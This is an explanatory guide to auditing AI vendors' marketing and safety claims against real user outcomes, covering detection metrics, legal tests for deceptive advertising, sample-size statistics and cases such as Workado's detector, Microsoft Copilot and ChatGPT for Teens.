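# Checking AI vendors' claims against what happens to users

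## What vendors claim and what counts as an outcome

Vendors, the companies that develop and sell artificial intelligence (AI) products, make many claims about them, such as that a chatbot answers questions accurately, serves everyone equally or keeps children safe. These claims can be stated or implied. Auditing a claim means comparing it with evidence about what the product does in use and what happens to its users. An auditor is anyone outside the vendor's product team who tests the claim, whether a regulator, a researcher, a journalist, a campaign group or a hired firm. An outcome is something users do or something that happens to them. The text a system shows them is not an outcome, and much of the difficulty of auditing comes from this distinction.

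Vendors make claims in documents with different purposes. A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, describes its tests, limits and safeguards. Help pages explain how a feature works and under what conditions. Safety posts announce new protections. Advertisements, sales material and short app store descriptions reduce all of this to a promise, so a promise and its conditions can appear on different pages. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adds vendors' answers to prospective buyers and the reports they write after incidents.

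Vendors may exaggerate in their technical documents as well as in their advertising. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) read 39 completed "FactSheets", forms with 23 open questions that a coalition of US state and local governments puts to AI vendors. Twenty-one contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a number for it. Where a number did appear, it could lack any description of the test, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Some vendors answered the question about performance with business figures, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". Interviews with vendors help to explain these answers, as many saw the form as a way to promote their products, and one hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Auditors would do well to treat a vendor's technical document as another claim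 until someone has checked it.

### Three kinds of claim

Suppose a vendor sells Tern, a chatbot that helps with homework. The vendor advertises that Tern "finds the right answer nine times in ten". This is a capability claim, which concerns how well a product performs a task. In its brochure for schools, the vendor adds that Tern "works equally well for every pupil". This is a representation claim, which concerns whom a product serves or what it presents itself as. Another example would be "a companion, not a clinician". On its safety page, the vendor says that Tern "alerts a parent when a teenager is in danger". This is a safety claim, which promises to prevent or limit a harm.

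Each kind of claim needs different evidence. To check the capability claim, an auditor needs questions with known answers and a comparator, meaning an alternative to judge the product against, such as web search. An average cannot show whether the product serves all pupils equally well. If one pupil in ten writes in a second language and gets a right answer only 60% of the time, the overall rate is still 90% when the other nine get right answers about 93% of the time. The safety claim concerns rare events, so a sample of ordinary homework sessions may contain none of them.

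Real announcements mix different kinds of claims. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a mode of its chatbot for users under 18. The company presented it as a better learning tool with "stronger built-in safety protections" (quoted in Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). It also said that teenagers could personalise the chatbot without "blurring the line between a useful tool and a human relationship" (quoted in Common Sense Media, *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*). An OpenAI executive told the US broadcaster NPR that the model "should not" claim to be a teenager's friend. That is a design aim, but many parents will hear it as a description of how the chatbot behaves, and an auditor has to decide which of the two to test.

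### From model to outcome

Between a vendor's laboratory and a user's life lies a chain:

model → deployed product → output → user action → outcome

The model is the trained network, which developers can use through an API, a programming interface that usually lacks the consumer app's added layers. Tern's vendor might test its model on a file of messages and find that it recognises 90% of those that suggest danger. The deployed product is the app that families use, which combines the model with hidden instructions, filters, memory, tools and, in this case, a system that links a teenager's account to a parent's. The output is a reply on the teenager's screen or a notification on the parent's phone. The parent may then read the notification or dismiss it, and the teenager may ring a helpline or learn not to type such things to Tern. These actions are outcomes in the broad sense, but this claim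 points to a later outcome, which is whether the teenager comes to harm.

Losses along the chain multiply. If the model recognises 90% of dangerous conversations, 70% of those come from accounts with a working link to a parent, and parents act on half of the resulting alerts, then parents step in for 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 31.5% of dangerous conversations. The vendor's 90% is true of the model, but reading it as a fact about families is what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls an abstraction error, which means judging a whole system from one part examined alone. Zhao draws a similar distinction for AI agents, programs that take actions such as sending email. Finding out what an agent did requires the record of a run, because its settings show only what it could do.

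Some of the links failed in a real product, ChatGPT for Teens. Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns for children's safety online, runs a Youth AI Safety Institute, whose researchers opened more than a dozen accounts with adolescent ages and linked each to a parent's account. They then posed as teenagers in crisis, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). Some outputs matched the claims. The chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play, and its answers in a crisis were shorter and better than before. Parental alerts, however, "hardly triggered at all", according to Tom Siegel, who led the work. Fowler, writing for the institute, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and chatted about self-harm for 15 minutes without setting off an alert, and other sessions that ran to an hour without setting one off. An earlier link also failed. Common Sense Media's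 *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen mode over many days of testing, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

OpenAI objected that the link between accounts takes several hours to become active and that the researchers had not waited long enough. Siegel replied that several of the accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no notifications. This answers the objection for those accounts, but not for the 15-minute session, which used a new one. Neither side's argument shows what happens to real users. The testers were playing roles, so their evidence covers the system's output but not what real teenagers and parents would have done. Critics who count a missed alert as an injured child are treating an output as an outcome, since the parent may already know. Vendors make the same mistake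 when they count a recognised message as a child protected.

### Recall, specificity, precision and prevalence

Percentages in claims about detection need care, because several different fractions can pass for "accuracy". Take 10,000 conversations between teenagers and Tern, with invented counts:

| | Teenager in danger | Teenager not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert sent | 80 | 198 | 278 |
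| No alert | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is how common true cases are, here 100 conversations in 10,000, or 1%. It depends on whether we count conversations or users, since those 100 conversations might come from 100 teenagers or from 15. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 9,702 of 9,900, or 98%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 of 278, or about 29%.

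Tern's vendor could truthfully advertise that the system classifies 97.8% of conversations correctly (80 plus 9,702, out of 10,000). But a system that never sent an alert would score 99%, so overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure of protection against anything rare.

Precision also moves when nothing about the system has changed. With recall *r*, specificity *s* and prevalence *p*,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)).

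At a prevalence of 1%, the system has the 29% precision given above. If only one conversation in a thousand is dangerous, the same system's precision is about 4%, and about 24 of every 25 alerts to parents are false alarms. A vendor that measures precision on a test file in which half the messages are dangerous will get about 98%, far higher than the precision families will experience. Critics can make a different mistake by counting every alert as a case of danger. In the table, that would put the rate of danger at 2.78%, nearly three times the true rate of 1%.

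Under these definitions, the test of ChatGPT for Teens gives evidence only about recall, because its conversations were scripted to warrant an alert. The test cannot show how often the product would send an alert about a teenager who was writing a sad story for school, and a vendor could fix the missed alerts by sending parents many false ones.

### Who audits

Government economists in the United States developed the first audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing, according to *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024). Two testers who differed only in ethnicity would approach the same landlord, and many such visits would reveal any difference in treatment. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) traces the method's extension to software to a 2014 proposal by Christian Sandvig and colleagues, who suggested studying online platforms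 with real or simulated users as the testers. Researchers later tested YouTube's recommendations with programs that impersonate viewers, and others asked real users to donate records of what a platform had shown them. Both methods can be used on chatbots with little change. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo yearly independent audits. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that ChatGPT's search function now falls under those duties, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026.

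An auditor's options depend a good deal on whether it has a contract with the vendor. A hired firm can see unreleased products and internal records, and can find a fault before it reaches anyone. But the vendor usually chooses and pays the firm. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants. HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, set the scope itself, and then drew criticism for misrepresenting the analysis.

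Regulators alone can demand documents and impose penalties. The UK's Information Commissioner, for example, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. But regulators' audits tend to examine procedures more than effects, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to follow such fast-changing products.

Journalists, campaign groups and academics choose their own targets and can publish what they find, but they mostly lack inside access. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of the leading AI systems at the end of 2025 saw only what an ordinary user sees. The companies they study can also retaliate against them. Birhane and colleagues compared audits across these fields and judged journalism's the most consequential. Investigations by the news organisations ProPublica and The Markup helped bring about a settlement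 that made Facebook give up an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. Campaign groups can speak for people who have been harmed and go to court for them, but they sometimes lack the staff for heavy statistical work, and their funding is worth checking. Common Sense Media's page *Youth AI Safety Institute*, for example, discloses money from both philanthropy and industry. Academics are strongest at measurement, but their work is the least likely to bring about consequences. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers on auditing, and among those that examined a product, model or algorithm, only 14% used the word "accountability" in the abstract.

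### Certificates and rankings

Certifying a vendor's internal procedures differs from testing its claims. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes how, under the EU's AI Act, bodies appointed by member states assess certain high-risk systems by examining the technical documentation and the vendor's risk management. Kuehnert and colleagues found that government buyers in the United States often rely on security and management certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO because no comparable scheme covers how a model behaves. These certificates are useful, but Tern's vendor could hold all of them, keep immaculate records, and still sell a product that never alerts a parent. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024) separates audits of a provider's governance, of a model before release, and of the applications built on it. Testing a claim made to users belongs mainly with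 the application audits, but it also extends to checking what happens to the users.

Ranking models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, covers only the first link of the chain. Brundage and colleagues list the familiar weaknesses that test questions leak into training data and that a benchmark may not measure the quality it is named after. Even a faultless ranking would only show a buyer which of ten models did best, and that model may still miss most teenagers in danger. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" to mean measuring the properties of a system. An auditor needs plenty of evaluation, but only as a means to verification, which requires a claim specific enough to turn out false. Zhao gives "our agent is safe" as an example of a claim that is not specific enough.

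## Turning a claim into a statement that can fail

Many of the claims that AI developers publish are too vague or incomplete for an outsider to check. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) collected 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and examined whether a reader could validate each one using only the information released with it. Chaudhury scored the claims on a six-field rubric designed to show whether someone else could reproduce them. Only 21%, or about 13, were directly verifiable. Claims failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the test procedure was not fully described, or outsiders lacked access to the setting in which the developer had run the test.

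Some of the other 79% may be accurate, because Chaudhury examined whether outsiders could check the claims, not whether they were true. The sample was also small. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule looked at 412 claims from model cards (short documents that accompany a model) and published evaluation reports, and rated 38.1% of them well supported. For safety claims, the figure was 26.3%. The two audits used different scales, so their percentages should not be compared directly, but in both, most claims were not well documented. An auditor working alone can do little about missing access, but can more easily fix ambiguous wording by writing down what would make the claim wrong.

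### Recording the wording

The first step is to save an exact copy of the claim and its date, because vendors change their pages, sometimes during an investigation. In its complaint against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reproduced pages it had captured on 3 October 2023 and 22 April 2024. By the time the case became public, the wording was gone from the company's website and the company had changed its name.

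It is best to save the whole page, because readers also draw conclusions from pictures and layout. Samsung's *Your companion to AI living* advertises a refrigerator that "recognizes select fresh foods", but the illustration next to that sentence shows the refrigerator listing 19 items, including bread and cheese. Help pages are worth saving too, with a note of whether the advertisement links to them, because vendors often state a product's limits only there.

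### Express claims, implied claims and puffery

An express claim is one that the vendor states outright, while an implied claim is one that a reader reasonably takes from the words and their setting. *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) is a good model for telling them apart because it lists each kind separately. It is a decision on Microsoft's office assistant by the National Advertising Division, which the US advertising industry set up in 1971 to judge advertising claims. One express claim was that Copilot can summarise "large amounts of data". The matching implied claim was that it has no important limits on the type, size, length or number of a user's files.

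Some advertising makes no factual claim. Lawyers call this puffery, meaning praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. If the vendor of Tern, the imaginary homework chatbot, wrote that "homework will never feel the same", nobody could prove it wrong. But a phrase that sounds like puffery can contain a factual claim. When Samsung called one of its products "the industry's smartest fridge", the division treated this as a claim to be better than every competitor. It found the claim supported because Samsung's system for connecting household devices was unique, according to *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Samsung Bespoke Refrigerator Claims Supported* (2025), published by BBB National Programs, which runs the division. It helps to ask what observation would prove the vendor wrong. If there is none, the auditor should leave the phrase alone.

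Workado's website shows how a vendor can make even a factual claim hard to disprove. The page said its detector was "so good" that it would flag text written by a human if the text "sounds robotic". This wording allowed a false alarm to count as evidence that the detector worked well.

### How the law reads an advertisement

The FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices in trade. Under the usual test, which the campaign group Free Press (2026) set out in comments to the FTC, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to show that the claim deceived any particular person. A legal case can therefore succeed without evidence about outcomes, and an auditor who finds no injured users has not shown that the claim is lawful.

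The National Advertising Division judges an advertisement by the overall impression it makes. A vendor must be able to support every message its advertising reasonably conveys, including messages it never intended, and cannot defend a claim by pointing to a more modest reading. An advertisement can mislead even if every statement in it is literally true. Disclosures must be clear and conspicuous, and they cannot contradict the main message. Microsoft argued that its business customers could question a salesperson during a sales process lasting about nine months, but the division replied that later explanations cannot correct a misleading advertisement that drew the customer in.

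These rules leave much to the reader's judgement. When there is no reliable evidence of how consumers understood an advertisement, the division's staff put themselves in the consumer's place. Campaigners and journalists do the same, usually without saying so, and people who already distrust a vendor may find implied promises that ordinary customers never noticed.

A survey with a control advertisement can replace this guesswork. Suppose Tern promises on its safety page to alert a parent when a teenager is in danger, but doesn't mention that the parent must first link two accounts. An auditor suspects that parents take this to mean that alerts work automatically. The auditor recruits parents of teenagers and randomly assigns each one to see either the real page or a control page, which is identical except for a prominent sentence about linking the accounts. Everyone first says in their own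 words what Tern promises on the page, and then answers a neutral question about whether a parent has to do anything before alerts will work.

Suppose that 58% of the first group answer that no set-up is needed, and 21% of the control group answer the same. The effect of the omission is the difference:

net effect = 58% − 21% = 37 percentage points.

The 21% would have given that answer anyway, because they were guessing, had not read carefully, or assumed that all such apps work automatically. Without a control group, the auditor would have blamed the advertisement for their answers too.

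The choice of control can bias the result in either direction. A blank page is too weak a control because everything else the advertisement conveyed is then attributed to the omission, which favours the critic. A control page with the missing condition in tiny print leaves the misleading message in place, and so favours the vendor. Surveying childless students instead of parents could skew the result either way. Even a perfect survey establishes only what people think the vendor promised, not whether Tern keeps the promise.

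### Evidence before the claim

Sellers in the United States must have evidence that gives them a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they make it. This evidence is called substantiation. The National Advertising Division decides how much is enough using factors that the FTC set out decades ago, including the type of product and claim, the benefit to consumers if the claim is true, the consequences if it is false, how easily the seller could obtain evidence, and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. A claim therefore calls for more testing when an error could mean a false alert about a teenager than when it could mean a wrong recipe suggestion.

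Requiring the evidence in advance is practical because a vendor that can advertise first and test later is testing its product on its customers, and only the vendor can easily find out how the product performs before anyone buys it. Under this rule, a claim fails if it is false. It also fails if the vendor lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim, even if a later study supports it.

Most auditors outside government cannot inspect a vendor's files, so they usually have to show that a claim is false or misleading. They can also ask the vendor which test results it had when the page was archived. A refusal does not prove that it had none, but a reply that cites a test of a different product or kind of user can quickly show that the vendor lacked support for the claim.

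### Fixing the terms of the test

Next, the auditor turns the claim into a statement with its terms filled in: the product version, the user group, the task, the measure, the threshold, the comparator and the period. Tern's vendor promises that the product "alerts a parent when a teenager is in danger". One testable version would be:

"In March, version 3.2 of the Tern app will notify the linked parent within ten minutes in at least 90% of conversations in which a user aged 13 to 17 states an intention to harm themselves. This applies only to users whose accounts have been linked to a parent's account for at least 24 hours."

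Almost every phrase in this version reflects a decision that the vendor left open. The 90% threshold is the hardest to justify because the advertisement contains no number. Taken literally, the claim means that parents get an alert every time, so one missed conversation would refute it, but few parents expect any device to be perfect. The auditor could use a figure the vendor has published elsewhere, or ask parents in the survey how many of ten such conversations they would expect to trigger an alert. The auditor should write down the threshold before testing, because someone who picks it after seeing a result of 84% can choose whether the product passes.

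The choice of user group can also change whether a claim passes or fails. In the earlier example, Tern's model recognised 90% of dangerous conversations, and 70% of those came from accounts with a working link to a parent. If every recognised conversation on a linked account produces an alert, Tern meets the 90% threshold among linked accounts. Across all teenage accounts, however, alerts reach parents in only 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of dangerous conversations, so Tern fails. If the advertisement never mentions linking, testing only the linked accounts favours the vendor. The fair approach is to test both versions and publish both results.

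An absolute promise like this one needs no comparator, but "safer" and "faster" can't be tested until the auditor has settled what the product is safer or faster than. The period matters because vendors sometimes advertise features before they exist. Jacobs reports in *Apple, Google, Microsoft, and Samsung revise advertising over exaggerated AI claims* that Apple described a set of AI features as "available now" when many of them were still in development. Most of the features arrived later, so a test the following year would have missed the problem.

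### Workado's 98.3%

The case against Workado depends on the difference between what the vendor claimed and what had been tested. *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), recommends asking what the claim is, what the test covered, and whether the test supports the claim. The FTC's allegations in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* provide answers to all three questions.

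Workado advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell human writing from AI writing "with 98.3% accuracy". Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it on a public website with their test results. They had trained it on summaries of research articles, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT. Workado took the 98.3% from the students' results on academic text, and did no testing of its own on the marketing copy and other plain text that its customers submitted.

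| | What Workado advertised | What the 98.3% came from |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A tool that colours each sentence red, orange or green | A model that sorts text into two classes |
| Type of text | Marketing copy, blog posts, essays | Academic text |
| Source of AI text in training | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and others | ChatGPT only |

The students had also tested the model on non-academic text, and their results were public. Its best overall accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%. It detected 53.2% of the non-academic texts written by AI, which is its recall. Either figure is enough to undermine the advertisement. The FTC charged that the 98% claim was false or misleading, or was unsubstantiated when Workado made it.

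When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, however, it said testing had shown an "accuracy rate" of just 53% on general-purpose content. That figure was actually the recall. The accuracy was 74.5%, about 24 percentage points below the advertised figure, but the press release made the gap look like 45 points. A senior official added that the product "did no better than a coin toss".

The complaint does not give the composition of the test, so suppose for illustration that both figures came from a single test on 1,000 texts, half of them written by AI. The model would flag 266 of the 500 AI texts. To reach 745 correct answers in total, it would also have to classify 479 of the 500 human texts correctly, which is a specificity of 95.8%. A coin toss would flag about 250 of the AI texts, nearly as many as the model, but it would also wrongly flag about 250 human texts, compared with 21 for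 the model. Unlike the press release, the complaint limits the comparison with a coin toss to customers who want to know whether their own AI-written copy would be detected, and recall is the relevant measure for them.

The FTC's complaint opens with a different concern, that such tools can lead to students being wrongly accused of cheating. That harm depends on specificity, for which the FTC gave no figure. The evidence also concerns the students' model, and the complaint describes no separate test of the website that customers used. None of this justifies the 98.3% claim, but an auditor who repeated the press release would have made the same kind of mistake as Workado, attaching a real number to the wrong description.

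Workado settled, so no court examined the facts. The FTC's final order bars the company from making claims about how effective its detectors are unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC on its compliance.

### Copilot, and what users say about their own productivity

Workado relied on a measurement of the wrong kind of text, while Microsoft used a survey of opinions to support a claim about productivity. Microsoft's website stated that after 6, 10 and more than 10 weeks with Copilot, "67%, 70%, and 75% of users say they are more productive". The figures came from a survey of 885 business users, who rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. The National Advertising Division accepted that the survey showed a perception of productivity, but found that it was a poor fit for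 the claim. Users know that Copilot is supposed to make them productive, which may influence their answers. The division recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

Microsoft reasonably replied that the sentence reported what users say, and users had said it. The division answered that exact percentages and time periods made the claim sound objective, and that the word "say" did not change this. Which side is right depends on how readers understood the page, and the decision cites no consumer survey on that. A control version that read "users feel more productive; we did not measure their output" could have tested the division's reading. Microsoft disagreed with some of the conclusions but agreed to follow the recommendations, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025). To support the stronger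 claim that users are more productive, Microsoft would need a trial that measured their work.

The division decided in Microsoft's favour on file limits, in a rare example of a reviewer using records of user behaviour to judge a claim. It found that Microsoft's pages implied that Copilot had no important limits on files. The actual limits included 80,000 words for summaries and 3,000 for rewriting, and Microsoft disclosed them only on support pages that the advertising did not link to. But Microsoft's diagnostic records from a typical working week showed very few failed or shortened results, and few customers had complained. The division concluded that the limits did not affect how people used the product, and asked for no change.

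That reasoning is sensible, but such records can miss users the limit affected. A customer who hit the limit once and gave up on uploading long files would appear in a later week's data to have no problem. The evidence also came from the vendor. An outside auditor would want to know how many users had ever hit the limit and what they did next.

Microsoft fared worse with the claim that Copilot worked "seamlessly across all your data". Its Business Chat could draft the text of a document but could not create the document in Word, so users had to copy and paste. The division recommended that Microsoft disclose this limit clearly. During the inquiry Microsoft also voluntarily withdrew five other productivity claims, including "Writing a first draft 43% faster". The division therefore never examined the evidence for them, so the case does not prove that the 43% figure was wrong.

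### Samsung's refrigerator

Jacobs makes roughly that mistake about Samsung. The company had advertised a refrigerator with a camera that "automatically recognizes what's in your fridge, so you always know what's inside". Jacobs writes that the National Advertising Division "found" that the camera could recognise only 33 food items, and only when they were clearly visible. But Samsung agreed to change the wording during the inquiry, and BBB National Programs states that the division did not review the claim on its merits. The limit of 33 is therefore a reported fact about the product, not a finding by the division. If the limit is right, the original claim was plainly too broad.

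The original wording said "always", so one unrecognised jar would refute it. The newer phrase, "select fresh foods", is more honest but much harder to test, because almost any performance is consistent with it until the auditor obtains the list of foods. The list also keeps changing. Samsung later gave the limit as 37 types of fresh food and 50 types of registered processed food, and then announced a version built on Google's Gemini model that would recognise more, so an auditor who buys the newest refrigerator to check an advertisement from 2025 is testing a different product.

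Voluntary withdrawals are common in the division's AI cases. In May 2026 Kami Vision, which sells a camera system meant to detect when an elderly person falls, dropped several claims, including one of very high accuracy, according to BBB National Programs' *In National Advertising Division Inquiry, Kami Vision Voluntarily Discontinues Claims* (2026). This was the division's fourth AI inquiry in 12 months, according to Mon's *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims* (2026). The process quickly removes doubtful wording from advertising, but families who already own the camera still do not know how many falls it misses.

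### US enforcement in late 2026

Unlike the division's decisions, the FTC's orders have the force of law, and the FTC has continued to bring cases over false claims about AI. It began a coordinated campaign, Operation AI Comply, in September 2024 and opened more than a dozen related cases in 2025, according to *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026). Many of the recent cases concern claims made to other businesses. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay a total of $930,000. They had sold an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to target advertisements based on conversations near people's devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of email lists sold at a markup.

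The FTC has become less willing to act against a tool because of what its users might do with it. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate fake customer reviews. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explains that the FTC no longer saw the mere possibility of misuse as a violation, and describes a policy of bringing fewer cases against AI tools as such while continuing to bring cases against deception. An auditor who hopes for federal action therefore has a better chance with evidence that a vendor made a false statement than with evidence that people misuse its product.

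In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy that would greatly extend the idea of an implied claim. Its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the law on deception to companies that market AI systems. The FTC argues that consumers reasonably expect these systems to aim for accurate and objective answers, so a company that secretly steers the answers towards another goal may be deceiving them. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, lists the draft's examples, which include steering for ideological reasons, under political pressure, or to avoid liability under state laws such as Colorado's. Errors caused by technical limits would generally not count as deception. A company could protect itself by disclosing its aims, though not in fine print.

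The draft drew strong objections. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) objects that the draft misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means for them. A promise to aim for accuracy is also hard to check, because it concerns the company's purpose, and a wrong answer looks the same whether it comes from deliberate steering or ordinary error. To tell them apart, an auditor would need the company's internal instructions and training records. Another part of the draft, which treats misrepresenting a system's error rate as possible deception, is easier to use because an outsider can measure an error rate.

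The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even a final version would carry limited weight, because a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency issues, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026).

The largest developers may soon face the same questions as Workado. On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News and ABC News reports summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). ABC reported that the inquiry covers alleged unfair or deceptive acts. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, expects system cards and incident records to serve as evidence. If the FTC treated system cards as claims to consumers,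 developers would need evidence for their safety statements on the day they published them. Neither broadcaster described the specific conduct under investigation, so it is too early to tell whether system cards are part of it.

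## Choosing measures and working out how much data is needed

After writing down a testable claim, an auditor has to decide what to count. The auditor counts cases of the benefit or harm in the vendor's claim, divides by the right denominator and compares the result with a fair comparator. The denominator is the total among which those cases occurred, such as all messages, users, alerts or miles. Workado's figures were misleading because people gave one measure the name of another, but a correctly named measure can also mislead.

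Suppose Tern's vendor cites parents' rating of the app, 4.7 out of 5, as evidence that it keeps its promise to alert them. Most of those parents have never needed an alert, so their ratings are almost no evidence about missed alerts. The number of alerts sent last year wouldn't be better evidence, because it leaves out every conversation in which Tern should have sent an alert but didn't.

### Averages, messages and users

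Averages can hide rare, severe failures. Imagine that graders mark 10,000 of Tern's answers out of 100. They give 9,990 answers a score of 95 and the other ten, which encourage a distressed pupil to self-harm, a score of zero. The average is 94.9. A rival that scored 94 on every answer would rank below Tern, although parents would prefer the rival. To check a safety claim, the auditor should count severe failures separately.

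The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. Say Tern gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 messages and its rival once in 5,000, but a typical Tern user sends 1,000 messages a year and a typical user of the rival sends 100. If each message carries an independent risk *p*, the chance that someone who sends *k* messages gets at least one harmful reply is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

This comes to 9.5% a year for a Tern user and 2.0% for a user of the rival. Tern is half as risky as the rival per message, but nearly five times as risky per user. The auditor should use the rate per message to check the claim "Tern's replies are safe" and the rate per user to check "Tern is safe for your child."

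Failures tend to cluster, often in long conversations. If 10,000 Tern users receive 1,000 harmful replies between them, those replies might reach 950 people or only 50, and the rate per message would be the same. Vendors' products usually look best when failures are reported per message. Critics can exaggerate the problem by reporting the share of users who have ever had a harmful reply, because that share keeps rising with time even if the product never changes. The share of users affected should therefore be reported for a stated period, such as a month.

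### What a clean test proves

An auditor who runs 300 tests and sees no failures has not shown that the failure rate is zero. The rule of three gives the highest rate that is still plausible. If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

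(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 tests with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

A claim by Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records, shows how much data this rule can require. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. (A hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output, and the two limits are equal.) Setting 3/*n* equal to 1/100,000 gives *n* = 300,000, so someone would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations.

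Even 300,000 outputs is a best case, because it assumes that reviewers find no severe errors and miss none. If they found one, the upper bound on the error rate would become about 4.74/*n*, and they would need roughly 474,000 outputs. If they found none but could catch only 80% of severe errors, they would need 375,000. Reviewing even 300,000 outputs takes 15,000 hours at three minutes each. A product whose true error rate is half the advertised limit would still usually fail the test, because it has only a 22% chance of producing 300,000 outputs without a severe error.

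Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, which was enough for such a test. If the advertised limit held, up to 54 of those 5.4 million would contain a severe hallucination. Complaints from hospitals could not replace the review, because a busy doctor may not notice that a fluent summary is wrong.

The Texas Attorney General found the figures "likely inaccurate" after an investigation and settled with Pieces in 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its error rate and stressed that the settlement was not a financial one, Healthcare Dive reported. Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG* reports that Pieces also said the state's press release "dangerously misrepresents" the agreement. The settlement therefore leaves the true rate unknown. It requires Pieces either to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate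 them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The metric needs a clear definition because "1 per 100,000" has no unit. If it means one severe error per 100,000 summaries, and a patient's stay produces 20 summaries, the rate is one severe error in every 5,000 stays.

### Margins of error and sample sizes

Most tests produce some failures, and then the auditor needs a confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the result. For a proportion *p* observed in *n* independent trials, the usual 95% interval is

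*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The testable version of Tern's promise requires an alert in at least 90% of dangerous conversations. Suppose an auditor runs 50 scripted conversations and Tern sends an alert in 42, or 84%. The interval runs from about 74% to 94%, which includes 90%, so Tern has neither passed nor failed. With 420 alerts in 500 conversations, the same rate, the interval narrows to between 81% and 87%, which is entirely below 90%, so Tern has failed. This formula is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval, which most statistical software offers, works better in those cases. When there are no failures, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, which can't be right, and the rule of three is needed instead.

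Comparing two products takes more data than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, using the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

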